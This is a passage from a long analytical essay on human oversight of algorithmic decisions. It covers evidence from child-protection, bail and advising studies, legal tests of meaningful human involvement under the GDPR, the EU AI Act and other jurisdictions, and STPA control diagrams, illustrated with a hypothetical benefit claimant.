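The study also gives reason for caution about measures of accuracy. In a first analysis, the software alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers who used it. After the county supplied corrected data, the software was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues now decline to say which is better. They add that an investigation can affect whether a child is later removed from home, which is the outcome the software predicts.

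#### A randomised trial

The strongest evidence that people and software can do well together comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 in another American child-protection agency. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to choose which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later remove the child. Teams chose to look up the score in at least 73 per cent of these decisions.

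Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Investigations rose among children who later came to harm and fell among children in better health. The teams investigated high-scoring children no more often than before, so they were not simply following the score.

The trial compares teams that had the tool with teams that did not, so it measures what the software adds to people's decisions. Grimon and Mills could not directly test whether people add anything to the software, the subject of the formula above, because letting the software decide alone was legally and practically impossible. They simulated that case instead and concluded that the teams with the tool would probably have done better than the software alone, for both child safety and equity. That conclusion is less secure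 than the finding about injuries.

Their results on race are also tentative, because Black children made up only about 4 per cent of the sample. Teams with the tool investigated fewer low-scoring Black children than teams without it, which brought the investigation rate for these children closer to that of other low-scoring children.

### Advisers who act on an alert

People can use discretion without overriding a system. At Georgia State University, software flagged students at risk of failing or dropping out, and an adviser decided how to respond, for example by recommending a different schedule or sending the student to an instructor. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses records from a randomised trial there with 1,037 students, 520 of whom received more intensive advising. Five advisers held 5,269 meetings with these students and recorded which of 20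 listed actions they took.

Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs that advisers were using information the software lacked. If advisers chose actions using only the university's records, their choices should be unrelated to later outcomes among students with identical records. For five actions, the choice was related to later grades or continued enrolment. On that basis, the researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". Advisers also mentioned details such as family circumstances and money troubles in their notes, which supports this reading.

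Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, because an adviser might recognise which students are struggling and still choose an action that does not help them. Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an intervention was expertly targeted. In the trial, the programme raised the graduation rate after six years at Georgia State, but none of the other ten institutions had significant gains. The programme combined alerts, specially trained advisers and regular reviews of degree plans, so the gain at Georgia State cannot be credited to discretion alone.

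### Green's objection to human oversight policies

Many laws and guidelines assume that people can reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of individual decisions. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

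Green argues that most research contradicts the assumption behind all three approaches. An agency can escape a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who clicks "approve". Discretion does not protect people if officials use it badly, as most of the bail judges did.

Policies that demand meaningful involvement generally call for reviewers to have the power to disagree, to understand the algorithm and to weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have the power to disagree. Explanations of how an algorithm works can increase people's trust in its wrong recommendations. People who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, without realising it. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then contradict themselves by asking the same staff to check its predictions.

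Green also objects that human review can legitimise a flawed system. The promise of review makes a doubtful algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and when something goes wrong, it shifts blame from those who chose the algorithm to the person who used it. Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as merely a second opinion when critics objected.

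The evidence for this objection shows that agencies and vendors defend themselves by pointing to human review, but not that they would have abandoned the systems without that defence. Still, the objection does not depend on reviewers always failing. Even a reviewer who caught most errors would not justify using a system that is wrong 96 per cent of the time, because the reviewer has no say over whether the agency uses it.

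The claim that people cannot provide useful oversight is too strong. Green acknowledges the finding by De-Arteaga and colleagues that hotline workers overrode many mistaken scores, and the trial by Grimon and Mills came after Green's paper. The record in the courts is mixed. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges respond to risk scores, Virginia's sentencing tool would have lengthened sentences for young people if judges had followed it consistently, but their departures from it reduced this harm. In Kentucky, though, judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The tool widened the racial gap in releases, and releases overall did not increase.

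Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing under Green's proposal, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain approval through a public process. This suits the mixed evidence better than a general rule for or against human review, since results from one office may not hold in another. Marta's city would have to estimate *e*, *h* and *f* in a pilot before the software handled real claims. Small agencies might have too few cases to do this well and would have to pool their results.

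### More automation, worse recovery

The degree of automation may also affect how well people catch mistakes. The dispute over levels of automation centres on the "lumberjack effect", the hypothesis that more automation helps with routine work but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. The name comes from the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the meta-analysis as supporting the hypothesis. It ranked the degrees within each experiment and measured how closely the ranking matched performance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for routine performance and about −0.3 when the automation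 failed, so the benefit was clearer than the harm. The harm seemed most likely when automation went from analysing information to also selecting an action, as it would in Marta's city if the software that adds up her wages also recommended refusal.

Whether the extra automation is worthwhile depends on how often the software fails. Suppose that with software that only analyses claims, caseworkers make errors in 4 per cent of cases when it works and 30 per cent when it fails. With software that also recommends a decision, they make errors in 2 per cent of cases when it works and 70 per cent when it fails.

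| Share of cases in which the software fails | Errors per 1,000 with analysis only | Errors per 1,000 with a recommendation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 45 | 34 |
| 10 per cent | 66 | 88 |

With these invented figures, the recommendation reduces errors only if the software fails in fewer than about 5 per cent of cases. A city that tested the software only on clean data could easily make the wrong choice.

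#### The dispute over realistic settings

Most of the 18 experiments took place in laboratories. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack model with professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not make crews significantly worse at dealing with a failure, and by the researchers' measure it improved their awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

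Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the software supporting the crews kept working, and it is unsurprising that better support helps people handle a fault in something else. They also point out that the study did not measure routine performance and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. The awareness measure, they add, tested whether operators knew which readings were important rather than what the readings were. The operators' ratings of their own experience followed the lumberjack pattern. Wickens and colleagues still accept that laboratory results may not apply to complex workplaces, and they call the question open.

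The disagreement is partly about method. Jamieson and Skraaning argue elsewhere that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so researchers should derive design principles from observing such systems instead of predicting performance from a level of automation. Other research doesn't resolve the disagreement. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that people in a complex control environment reported less workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performed most consistently at the highest level. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that partial automation led drivers to look away from the road much more often in some earlier studies but not in others.

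The objection about the valve is convincing, and it affects how far the laboratory results apply to benefit offices. In the meta-analysis, failure performance meant how well people did a task by hand after the automation had stopped. When the software double-counts Marta's wages, it keeps running and produces a normal-looking total, so the caseworker has no signal to take over. Recovering from a breakdown mostly requires skill, but here the caseworker first needs a reason to check the total. The hotline fault in Allegheny County is therefore a closer comparison for public agencies than most of the simulator studies, although it involved only one degree of automation.

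### Why results differ between workplaces

#### Time and workload

Time pressure can't explain the difference in review between the bail judges and the child-protection teams. The judges usually decided before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and the social workers also had only minutes for each family, but they used the time differently. The judges mostly decided alone from a report, while members of the social work teams looked up different records and discussed the case together. The score may also have saved the teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history. Notes from the meetings suggest that teams paid more attention to recent changes in the family when they had the score. The gains were largest in complicated cases and those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

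Software can also use up the time it was supposed to save, as when the vendor's update tripled the number of flagged cases in Marta's city. This is likely to lower *h*, because finding a duplicate employer takes a full review, but a hasty caseworker can still override a correct recommendation.

#### Private information

Reviewers are unlikely to do better than an algorithm unless they have private information, meaning facts that are not available to the software. The hotline workers heard the call and could open the original records, which still contained the history that the faulty score had left out. They had also learned the job before the software was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well.

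Private information can also make decisions worse. Angelova and colleagues trained a second algorithm to imitate judges' decisions using only the facts available to the original one. The best judges did better than their imitation, so the other information they used must have helped. The rest did worse than theirs and would have improved by applying their own habits consistently to those facts alone. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and the others to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

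Extra information about a case is therefore useful only if the reviewer can tell which parts of it matter. The payslips are valuable private information for Marta's caseworker because they are direct evidence of Marta's income, but an impression that she was evasive on the telephone probably isn't useful.

#### Incentives

Closer public scrutiny changes how often people override recommendations, but does not necessarily make them better at deciding when to. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies judges who faced competitive elections. Just before an election, they were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and soon afterwards they returned to normal. Misconduct rates barely changed. The judges' behavior likely shifted because voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but rarely about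 defendants who were detained needlessly.

Earlier laboratory research, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that making people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. The two results are compatible if accountability works only when someone also checks whether the decision was right. Election pressure mainly gave judges a reason to avoid one kind of mistake.

#### The cost of overriding

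A recommendation can change a decision without giving the official new information. In June 2011, Kentucky began adding explicit recommendations in some cases to the risk predictions that judges already had for each defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright attributes this to a change in what judges risked by their decisions, perhaps because a judge who followed the recommendation could point to it if the defendant committed a crime.

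*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* models the same idea formally. It treats a recommendation as a default and assumes that departing from it has a downside for the decision-maker. A doctor may believe that a patient needs a different treatment and still follow the recommended procedure for fear of the consequences.

Making overrides harder can make decisions better or worse, because it can discourage both bad and good overrides. Suppose that Marta's city requires a supervisor's signature for each override. In the original example, *h* was 0.40, *f* was 0.05 and the final error rate was 10.5 per cent. If the signature discourages mainly careless overrides, so that *h* falls to 0.30 and *f* to 0.02, the error rate drops to 8.8 per cent and review becomes worthwhile. If it discourages mainly difficult but correct overrides, so that *h* falls to 0.15 and *f* only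 to 0.04, the error rate rises to 12.1 per cent.

It also matters which overrides need approval. Allegheny County requires a supervisor's approval to leave a high-scoring family alone but not to investigate a low-scoring one, which pushes workers towards investigation. If Marta's city required a signature only to pay a claim that the software recommends refusing, caseworkers would correct fewer wrongful refusals but could still turn a correct payment into a refusal with one click.

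## How the law tests whether a human is really deciding

A court or regulator that examines Marta's refusal will have job descriptions, screenshots, logs and staff testimony, but rarely estimates of how often caseworkers catch the software's mistakes. The legal rule it applies determines which of this evidence matters.

Some rules exempt a decision from the restrictions on automated decisions if a person takes part in it. Others require a person to take part, however good the software is. Under the first kind of rule, an organisation can avoid the restrictions altogether by using a nominal reviewer, someone who formally makes the decision but only passes on the software's output, as long as this goes undetected. Under the second kind, the organisation still has all its other obligations.

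### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

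On an actor-task map, the word "solely" in Article 22 seems to concern only the entry for who approves the decision to grant or refuse. In Marta's city that is a caseworker, so on a literal reading the article doesn't apply. Green criticises this way of avoiding the rule.

Joint guidelines on the GDPR from European data protection authorities close part of the loophole of using nominal human involvement to avoid Article 22. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes their two main statements, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer should also be competent and consider all the relevant data. But the guidelines still place the decision at the reviewer's step in the process.

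### The SCHUFA ruling step by step

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took a different approach in a case about credit scores. SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies lenders with scores predicting whether consumers will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that lenders made the actual decisions.

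The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU said that it could, and reasoned as follows:

1. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it has legal or similarly significant effects.
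2. The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble says that a decision may include "a measure", so the term is broad enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
3. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data, which meets the condition about automated processing.
4. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly.
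5. It follows that where a score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit", producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

The court supported this reading by pointing to the purpose of the law. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, scoring would count only as preparation and would escape Article 22. The applicant then could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it would not have made an automated decision, or get one from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the score was calculated.

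The ruling combines SCHUFA's automated scoring with the effect of how banks use the score. Having a bank employee sign the refusal therefore makes no difference unless the bank gives the score less weight. On an actor-task map, the court moved the test from the row for choosing to the row for analysing, and asked how far the analysis determines the choice.

The court describes Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised it. It had serious doubts, because the German statute regulates how businesses use scores but not how agencies create them.

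#### How strong is "strongly"?

The weakest point in the reasoning is the step from a score to a decision. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law commentary site, notes that this was the disputed step and that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling does not establish how often lenders must follow a score before it plays a determining role.

Suppose the software in Marta's city recommends refusal in 600 claims and caseworkers refuse 588 of them, or 98 per cent, which looks like "almost all". Suppose other caseworkers then review the same 600 files without seeing the recommendation and refuse 540. The recommendation accounts for about 48 refusals, or 8 per cent of the files. A court that considered only the 588 would probably find that the software determined the outcome, but it might decide otherwise if it also knew about the 48. The 48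 is a better measure of the software's influence, but few agencies could supply it because it requires a blind review.

The argument about a gap in protection is also weaker when the same organisation runs the software and makes the decision, since the city can be asked to explain both. But the broad reading of "decision" does not require two organisations, and Marta's city bought its scoring model from a vendor that may not have explained it fully.

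*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later case about that explanation, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check, although her credit score was good. In February 2025 the CJEU held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. For Marta, a useful explanation would list the three wage records behind the total of 2,400, so that she would see at once that two of them came from the same employer.

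### What regulators count as meaningful

The Dutch authority published a consultation draft of its guidance in March 2025 and the final version that July. The guidance groups the criteria under four headings, and most of them correspond to entries in the second table of the map of Marta's city.

- **The person:** Reviewers need room to consider facts the algorithm ignores. An address field may be empty because someone has a protected address, and a suspiciously large amount may be a misplaced comma. If reviewers have no such room, the decision may still count as solely automated.
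- **Technology and design:** The screen can steer the reviewer, for example by showing a risk score in red or offering only "yes" and "no" where an official could once have arranged something in between.
- **Process:** Reviewers need enough time and the authority to overrule the output, and they should not suffer for using it.
- **Governance:** The organisation documents its policy, trains reviewers, monitors their work and remains responsible for the result.

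The draft warns that this is not a checklist, because not every criterion fits every process. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the final version in more mandatory terms and mentions override rates as a monitoring measure.

Timing also matters under the draft. Human intervention is likely to be less meaningful if the person only checks a finished output, because the decision has essentially been made by then, though a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful. In Marta's city, this favours asking a caseworker about uncertain employer matches over asking them to approve a refusal.

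Assessing the criterion of authority takes more than reading a job description. Polish employment officials had the formal power to change a jobseeker's category, which would have satisfied an inspector who read only the rules, but they rarely used it. The Dutch authority cites research that helps explain why. A handbook told staff that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

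An organisation's interests can also conflict with the reviewer's task. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre that included experiments with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and employees tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Training and authority would not correct this, because these reviewers could have disagreed with an unfair recommendation but had reasons not to.

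#### Deciding and deciding well

In its 2025 paper, the EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions, which is a stricter test than Article 22 seems to require. The reviewer in the earlier example who corrected 40 wrong recommendations and spoiled 45 right ones was clearly using judgement, so a court might well accept that a human had decided. But the reviewer would not meet the EDPS's definition, because the decisions got worse overall.

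I think the two questions are best treated separately. Article 22 protects people from having no one consider their case, while the EDPS is concerned with whether that consideration does any good.

The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a process is automated where people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to design the oversight as if the system ran alone. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so this is design advice and does not shift the burden of proof in court.

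The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns such advice into evidence that an auditor could ask for, including a task description that explicitly mentions the power to override, a maximum workload per shift, a log of all overrides and a regular audit of sampled decisions. EU institutions can use it to assess themselves, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal test of compliance.

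#### Choosing whom to review

A person may examine every selected case properly and still have no influence on who gets selected. In its October advice, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepts automated risk selection without specific legislation if the agency using it has first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and if people assess the selected cases with meaningful intervention. Marta's city would struggle to meet the second condition after the vendor's update, when most flagged cases got only a quick check.

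Selection can also cause harm before any review. The EDPS gives the example of a system that identifies people for arrest and search, some of whom the police release after a human assessment. Similarly, a claimant whose flagged claim waits for weeks may fall behind with the rent even if a caseworker eventually approves it. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a flag with effects this serious could itself be a decision.

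### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to the European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Hayes Solicitors' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI* gives the example of a tool that ranks job applications, which stays high-risk even if a manager approves the final hire. The test is whether the system materially influences the decision, which resembles the test in the SCHUFA ruling.

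Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to this must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
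- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

On the actor-task map, these requirements concern what a person sees and can change. They fairly closely match two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, causal power and epistemic access. The requirement about automation bias is weaker, because people can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning.

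Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as Marta's city) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers the person named in the map as well as the software's controls. A caseworker with four minutes per file arguably lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time.

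Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Suppose each of them catches 40 per cent of false matches. If they work independently, 36 per cent of false matches get past both (0.6 × 0.6), compared with 60 per cent for one reviewer. If the second always agrees with the first, 60 per cent still get through. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, so it may not apply where a false match does the most harm.

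#### When the duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed most of them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for benefits, hiring and credit scoring;
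- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates;
- **2 August 2030** for older systems intended for public authorities, unless a significant change in design brings them under the Act sooner.

Older private-sector systems come under these duties only if their design changes significantly, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also points out. A company that starts using a hiring tool in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design may never have to comply.

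If Marta's city had its system running before December 2027, it could have until August 2030 to comply. That would depend largely on whether the vendor's update counts as a significant change in design. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

### Rules in other countries

#### United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The test therefore depends on how strongly the earlier analysis shapes a decision as well as on who approves it.

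The Act also generally lets organisations make solely automated decisions without meeting one of the three exceptions in the EU's rule, although stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention and a way to contest them. A nominal reviewer therefore lets a British organisation avoid offering these safeguards, whereas in the EU a nominal reviewer may let an organisation avoid a prohibition.

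The Act does not define "meaningful", and a minister may make regulations about what does or doesn't count. In guidance on AI that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

#### California

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology, whose requirements businesses must meet from January 2027, define human involvement in the most detail. They apply when a business uses technology to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, in significant decisions about matters such as loans, housing, jobs and healthcare. To count as involved, a person must:

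1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A reviewer must meet all three parts of the test. A manager who can reject a score but never looks at the application would fail the second part, and an analyst who studies the application but can't change the result would fail the third. A business whose reviewers meet all three parts does not have to give the notices or offer the opt-outs that the regulations otherwise require.

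The second part comes closest to examining actual judgement because it concerns what the person does as well as what they are allowed to do, but it doesn't specify how thorough the analysis must be. The regulations cover businesses, not public agencies, so they wouldn't apply to Marta's caseworker.

#### Canada

Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making ties human involvement to the likely impact of the decision. Departments complete a questionnaire to place a system at one of four levels, which range from little impact that is easily reversed to very serious, irreversible effects. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

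This is a duty rule, and it requires human effort where mistakes do the most harm. On the actor-task map, it concerns who makes the final choice, but the Dutch authority expects a check to achieve least at that stage. If the questionnaire placed a benefit system like the one in Marta's city at a higher level, the caseworker's click on "refuse" would appear to satisfy this requirement, even though the mistake happened two stages earlier.

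#### Germany and Italy

German administrative law limits full automation according to the kind of task, rather than what a person does in the process. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a decision entirely by automated means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement in the matter. The second condition resembles the distinction between deterministic and nondeterministic tasks.

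The rule depends on what the law leaves open, not on whether the facts need judgement, as they do when the city works out Marta's income. Legislators can make full automation possible by replacing discretion with more detailed rules, as the Dutch did for student grants.

A separate provision in German social law suits Marta better. It allows full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it requires the authority to consider relevant facts that the person supplies and the automated procedure would miss. If Marta wrote on her form that she had only two employers, the authority would have to take that into account.

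Under Italy's Law 132 of 2025, public bodies may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for the outcome. However, an official can be responsible for a decision without having had a realistic chance to change it.

### How a nominal reviewer could pass

The table compares the entry that each rule examines with the easiest way to satisfy it without much judgement.

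| Rule | Entry in the actor-task map | What it tests | How a nominal reviewer could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | Who approves the outcome | Presence | Click "approve" |
| Article 22 after the SCHUFA ruling | How far the analysis determines the choice | Influence of the output | Override often enough that the output no longer seems decisive |
| Dutch guidance | What the person sees, their time and their authority | Power, and judgement through monitoring | Point to policies and training that the workload makes irrelevant |
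| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | What the person sees and can change, and who holds the role | Power | Complete the training and never use the controls |
| UK Act | Who approves, and how far profiling shapes the decision | Presence, with some regard to judgement | Copy the software's explanation into the file as reasons |
| California | Knowledge, information and authority | Power and judgement | Open the file briefly and record it as analysis |
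| Canada, higher levels | Who makes the final choice | Presence | Make the final click |
| Germany, section 35a | Whether the task involves discretion | The type of task | Sign the decisions that the law does not allow software to make alone |
| Italy, Law 132 | Who answers for the outcome | Responsibility | Accept responsibility for whatever the software recommends |

A regulator would probably recognise some of these tactics. The authorities' joint guidelines already reject a bare click as human involvement. But several tactics produce the same paperwork as real review, and an override rate is especially poor evidence of whether a human is deciding. According to the EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. As with the Durham police, the figure does not show whether officers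 deferred to the system or agreed with it, and a regulator who demanded more overrides might just get more mistakes.

Planted errors are better evidence of whether reviewers are really deciding. The Dutch authority suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation plants misleading outputs and checks whether reviewers notice. It also suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list of those the algorithm flagged, so that reviewers can't treat being on the list as a sign of guilt.

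Marta's city could add 50 invented claims with double-counted wages and 50 correct ones. If caseworkers caught 10 of the errors and wrongly overrode one correct recommendation, *h* would be about 0.2 and *f* about 0.02. If 10 per cent of recommendations were wrong, caseworkers with those rates would correct 20 mistakes in every 1,000 cases and introduce 18. These estimates are rough, as the true value of *h* could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.3, but they would be far more informative to a regulator than a job description. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum for either figure.

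Reviewers who feel watched during testing may become less willing to challenge the algorithm openly. The Dutch authority therefore advises organisations to be careful about how they monitor reviewers and explain the monitoring to them.

Even a good result for the whole office would not prove that anyone considered Marta's claim. A court would need a record of her case showing, for example, whether the caseworker opened the payslips and what income they wrote down before the software showed its total. Recording an estimate first would produce this evidence as part of the ordinary work. The Dutch authority also recommends this procedure as a way to test whether reviewers have room for their own judgement.

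## Diagrams of control and feedback

A record of Marta's case might prove that the caseworker never opened her payslips, but it would not explain why caseworkers skip payslips, or why the software keeps double-counting other people's wages after Marta wins an appeal. To explain that, an analyst has to trace how people and software affect one another over many cases. A control diagram helps by showing who can act on what, and what information they get back.

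### How to read a control diagram

A control diagram consists of loops. In each loop, a controller takes control actions to steer a controlled process, and feedback shows the controller the process's state. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which adapts hazard analysis to AI systems, a controller is any algorithm, person or organisation that can make decisions or act to control something.

A controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the state of the process. For a person, this is what they believe is going on. Thomas (2024) uses a spacecraft to illustrate how a false picture causes harm. An onboard computer is meant to switch off the thrusters after landing. While the craft is still in the air, its legs unfold and vibrate, and the computer receives a false signal that the craft has touched down. It switches off the thrusters, and the craft crashes. No part has to break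 for this to happen. Marta's refusal follows the same pattern. The total of 2,400 is the false signal, and the caseworker is the controller who relies on it.

Controllers appear above whatever they control. Downward arrows show control actions, upward arrows show feedback, and horizontal arrows show other information passing between actors at the same level. Many boxes have arrows both above and below them. A caseworker, for example, controls a claim but is also controlled by a manager.

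It isn't always obvious which arrows should point down. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method that uses these diagrams, ties control to authority and purpose. A pilot who declares an emergency obliges air traffic control to respond, but air traffic control still directs the pilot. By this test, Marta's appeal is feedback, although the city has to respond to it. The software's recommendation is also feedback, because it gives information about the claim to the caseworker, who makes the decision, however strongly the recommendation sways them. If the software refused claims unless the caseworker objected, it would be a controller.

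An arrow in a control diagram shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not mean people obey instructions, or that feedback arrives or is accurate. Like an actor-task map, the diagram therefore shows formal discretion but not exercised discretion.

### Losses and hazards

The method in the handbook is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed to find out how a system could cause harm before it does. Many older methods of safety analysis look for a chain of failures. STPA also covers harm that arises when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. It has four steps:

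1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which is the diagram of all the loops.
3. Identify unsafe control actions.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain how those actions could come about.

A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, so the method is not limited to injuries and crashes. For the city's rent support, the losses might be:

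- **L1:** Someone who qualifies gets no support.
- **L2:** The city pays someone who does not qualify.
- **L3:** A claimant falls behind with the rent while waiting.

A hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst conditions. Two hazards cover these losses:

- **H1:** The city's decision on a claim does not fit the claimant's true income (L1, L2).
- **H2:** A claimant who qualifies has no payment when the rent is due (L3).

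H1 does not always end in a loss. Marta may appeal and win quickly, but in the worst case she never appeals. "The software counts wages twice" is not a hazard in this sense, because it names a cause inside one component. Leveson and Thomas keep causes out of the first step because including them narrows the analysis too early. An analyst who starts with the matching software may overlook other causes of the same wrong decision, such as a misread payslip.

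Reversing each hazard gives a constraint the system must meet. The city's decisions must fit claimants' true incomes, and payments must arrive before the rent is due. Meeting the first constraint makes the second harder to meet, because checking an income takes time.

### The benefit review as a control structure

The actor-task map of Marta's city has a row for each task. The control structure has a row for each loop.

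| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Sets the cutoff for matching names | Matching software | Results on test data |
| Manager | Accepts or rejects a new flagging score | Scoring model | The vendor's summary |
| Manager | Sets a target for closing cases | Caseworkers, through the supervisor | Number of cases closed |
| Caseworker | Grants or refuses | Marta's claim | The software's total and recommendation; payslips only if the caseworker opens the file |
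| Appeal officer | Upholds or reverses a refusal | Marta's claim | Marta's letter and payslips |

Marta has no row because she controls none of the others. She sends information upwards, first on her form and later in her appeal.

On the diagram, the software sits between the claim and the caseworker, in the same place as the spacecraft's touchdown signal. Whoever controls the software determines what the caseworker sees. The designer never decides a claim, but their cutoff affects the feedback every caseworker relies on.

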